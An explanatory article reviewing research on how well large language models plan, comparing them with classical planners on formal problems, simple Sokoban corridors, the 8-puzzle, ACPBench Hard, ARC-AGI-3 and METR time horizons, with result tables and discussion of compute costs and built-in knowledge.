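In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did well on some planning tests and badly on others. According to The Decoder's *Even OpenAI's o1-preview fails at travel planning*, researchers from four institutions found that it solved nearly 100% of their Blocksworld problems, while most other models solved fewer than half, but that it did badly at planning trips. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kambhampati's group in which o1-preview solved only about 10–12% of Sokoban problems alone and about 43% as part of an LLM-Modulo system, at a much higher cost.

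### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test, and the 2026 version of their paper includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the exact problems in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

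Each model got the rules, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and couldn't use tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it. Any valid plan counted as correct, however long.

Corrêa and colleagues compared the language models with three classical planners. LAMA is the usual baseline for language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a section of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The researchers also made a second version of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

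| Program | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't solve formal planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than any of the planners. The plans were often long, and several had more than 200 steps. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. To have an even chance of writing a plan that long correctly, a model must average no more than about one uncorrected mistake per 2,500 steps.

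*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* argues that the drop on problems with scrambled names confirms that such progress comes from knowledge of the world rather than search. GPT-5 lost 26% of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, so both clearly rely on the names. The argument is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 6% and still nearly matched the best planner.

Gemini's lead over that planner, on the other hand, is small. Eleven problems is 3% of the total, and chance plays a part when a model gets only one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro even solved four more Blocksworld problems with scrambled names than with the original ones. The lead also depends heavily on which domains are in the test:

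| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | take passengers to their floors in an elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
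| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats, as Corrêa and colleagues point out. Excluding those two domains, it solved 156 problems, fewer than any of the three planners (158, 171 and 181). It was weakest in Rovers and in Sokoban, where looking ahead matters more than in most of the other domains.

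### Recipes and recognition

A model can solve some of these problems without comparing alternatives. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning, which Google lets users read, often followed a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. The recipe works for any number of blocks and moves each one at most twice. A model following it doesn't need to search, but it does need to keep track of the blocks for hundreds of steps.

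This recipe would often fail if the goal were the shortest possible plan, because it takes apart stacks that are already partly right. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plans.

Gemini could also have remembered a solution method from its training text. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the scrambled names, but never the other four domains. It might notice, for example, that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban.

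Recognition doesn't seem to explain much of Gemini's success, though. Scrambling reduced its total from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If the model had depended on recalling a familiar domain, its total should have fallen far more in the domains it didn't recognise. It probably worked out a usable method from the rules themselves, at least in Childsnack and Spanner, which is more than retrieving a stored plan even if the method is simple.

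The newest model Corrêa and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results may understate what the best language models can do now.

### What the comparison says about built-in knowledge

Gemini's narrow win over hand-written planners might look like support for Sutton's view.

But the language models used far more computing power than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory, over 120 times what each planner had, and it solved fewer problems. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they match a planner's score. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning when names were scrambled, sometimes reaching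 its limit of 65,536 tokens.

That is consistent with Sutton's view, since he expects general methods to win by using more computation, but it means we can't tell from the test which approach is better with equal resources. For a company that needs to schedule thousands of deliveries a day and can write down the rules, a classical planner is still the obvious choice. A language model has the advantage of working from an ordinary description, so no engineer has to translate the problem into PDDL.

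### Failures on simpler puzzles

Models that write valid plans of several hundred steps also fail at puzzles a child could solve. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on the simplest kind of Sokoban. Each puzzle is a corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep walking in one direction to push the box onto the target.

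They used 20 corridor lengths, from 5 to 100, and turned each corridor to face four ways. The models did fairly well on short corridors, but accuracy declined once a solution took more than about 25 moves, and nearly all attempts at the longest corridors failed. Monti and colleagues suggest that small mistakes build up. If a model has a probability *p* of miscounting at each square, its chance of success in a corridor of length ℓ is about

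(1 − *p*)^ℓ

With *p* at 2%, this gives 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100.

A corridor requires no planning because the player has no choices to compare. A model that knows exactly what to do will still fail if it writes 61 moves instead of 60. Monti and colleagues think counting is the main problem, though their paper also describes the result as a possible fundamental limit on forward planning.

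Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They had GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in PDDL, a formal planning language, and let a classical planner solve it. This helped only slightly, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong. In 320 runs, it made only seven errors in PDDL itself.

The 25-move limit therefore doesn't apply to planning in general. Corrêa and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which solved 10 of the 45 Sokoban problems. A PDDL problem names every square, so a model doesn't have to count a row of identical symbols. Monti and colleagues didn't test any of the newer Gemini models, so their results can't show whether those models also lose count.

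The 8-puzzle is a better test of planning. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty space, and the player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the solution, so an ordinary computer can search them all quickly.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Llama model on 50 of these puzzles, without letting them run code. GPT-5-Thinking solved only 8% when given just the rules, but 30% when given three worked examples of a simple search procedure, the best result for any model. The same examples made GPT-5-mini do worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with just the rules and none with either kind of worked example. Most failures came from illegal moves, which suggests the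 models had lost track of the board.

Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue from the last valid position, with up to three more attempts. GPT-5-Thinking's best result rose to 68% when the researchers also told it what had gone wrong and how many moves remained in the shortest solution. On average, each solved puzzle took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens, and the solutions had 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

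In a final experiment, the researchers gave the models a list of valid moves and asked them to choose one at a time. None solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which counted as a failure. GPT-5-mini usually moved aimlessly until it reached the limit of 50 moves.

The set-up made the task harder than it needed to be. At each turn, the models saw only the current board, the valid moves and their previous move, so they had no record of where they had already been and couldn't save a good route for the next turn. Still, a system that could reliably find the shortest solution would have found it again each time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these four models couldn't reliably find the shortest solution, but weaker evidence about an agent that can keep notes.

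Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance depended heavily on the task. It solved 161 of Corrêa and colleagues' large planning problems but almost none of these small puzzles. In the 8-puzzle, putting one tile in place often means moving another out of place, so a simple recipe isn't enough, as it can be in block-stacking problems, where every stack can first be emptied onto the table. The two studies also used different prompts and settings, which may account for some of the gap.

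### Single steps and distant consequences

A failed plan doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. Kokel and colleagues therefore built ACPBench Hard to test eight parts separately, with 1,040 questions from 13 domains. Some questions are about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action will change. Others require looking further ahead, for example to name a fact that can never become true, an action that can never become possible, or a landmark, which is a fact that every successful plan must bring about at some point. In a delivery problem, a landmark might be that a package is inside a truck.

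Most of the 15 models tested were from 2024, and the newest were the GPT-oss models of 2025. The best overall was o1-preview, which predicted the effects of an action correctly 89% of the time and chose a useful next action 80% of the time. But it named a landmark only 56% of the time, and an action that could never become possible only 12% of the time.

When a question asked for every action currently possible, one missing or extra action made the answer wrong, and o1-preview scored 44%. Some mistakes were again about counting. When it had to give the position of the first invalid action in a plan, 86% of its wrong answers were off by one.

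The test may also underestimate reasoning models. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-oss models, while DeepSeek-R1 often writes many thousands before it answers. R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, a model without that kind of reasoning, on six of the eight skills. The limit probably cut off much of R1's reasoning, since learning to reason is unlikely to have made it worse at so many planning skills.

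Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to 11 other models, including members of the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They tried each model with direct answers, with written reasoning, and with files in which it could record the positions it had explored. Then they looked for a statistical model that would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best compromise between simplicity and accuracy used two separate abilities:

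P(right) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns the difference between each ability and its requirement into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and 20% on the other gets the question right 18% of the time.

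Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability that mainly concerns single steps, but barely improved the one that concerns what is reachable and what is unavoidable. Letting models keep files didn't help much either, since seven of the eight models that could use them properly did no better overall than with written reasoning alone.

This weakness matters because judging what is still possible is a large part of look-ahead, as the stuck boxes in Sokoban show. But the largest models Huang and colleagues tested have only 27 billion weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far larger problems than these models could probably manage, so the leading models may not share this weakness.

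*Plan-Bench* (October 2026), which is unrelated to the older PlanBench, uses pictures of physical situations instead of formal rules. Its 699 questions cover space, time and plans with several steps. It tested 28 models that can read both images and text, and the best got 75.0% right. Larger models generally did better, and reasoning before answering helped most with the multi-step plans. The questions don't require a model to carry out its plan.

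### Unfamiliar games and the help around the model

Formal planning problems state their rules, but the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI model scored 0.50%. In July, the model Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

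OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation that month, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, which is the text and other information available to the model when it chooses a move.

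A long game produces more information than a model can easily use at once, so how well the model plays can depend heavily on what the software keeps. Without a good record, the model may have to rediscover a rule or may repeat a move that already failed. The model was the same in both tests, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from the software around it. Astra evidently had most of the abilities it needed to choose good moves, but it couldn't always use them with the standard harness.

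In the dispute about built-in knowledge, Brooks would certainly count the context management as human ingenuity, because people designed it. But managing context well isn't the same as knowing how to play a particular game, so Sutton could reasonably call it a general method, as long as its designers did not tailor it to this test. The 99.9% is a score for the model and its software together, and it doesn't show how well the model would do with less help.

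### Long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The figures in this table for 2025 models come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and those for the two 2026 models come from METR's later measurements.

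| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 2025 figures may be somewhat too high. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks are too short. Even so, the time horizon has grown greatly in little more than a year.

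A model that only reacted to its immediate situation would probably fail at many of these tasks, so the trend is some evidence of better planning. The evidence is indirect, because a task can take a person all day without requiring much planning, for example if there is a lot to read or write. A model may also know a standard procedure that a person would have to look up, or write in a minute what takes a person an hour.

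Software tasks also allow a lot of trial and error. If a program doesn't work, the agent can read the error message, change a line and run it again. An agent that works this way, like Yang and colleagues' transformer in its mazes, can finish a long task while looking only a step or two ahead, if its mistakes are easy to undo. It would do much worse in a task where an early mistake can't be undone, as in Sokoban. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of task.
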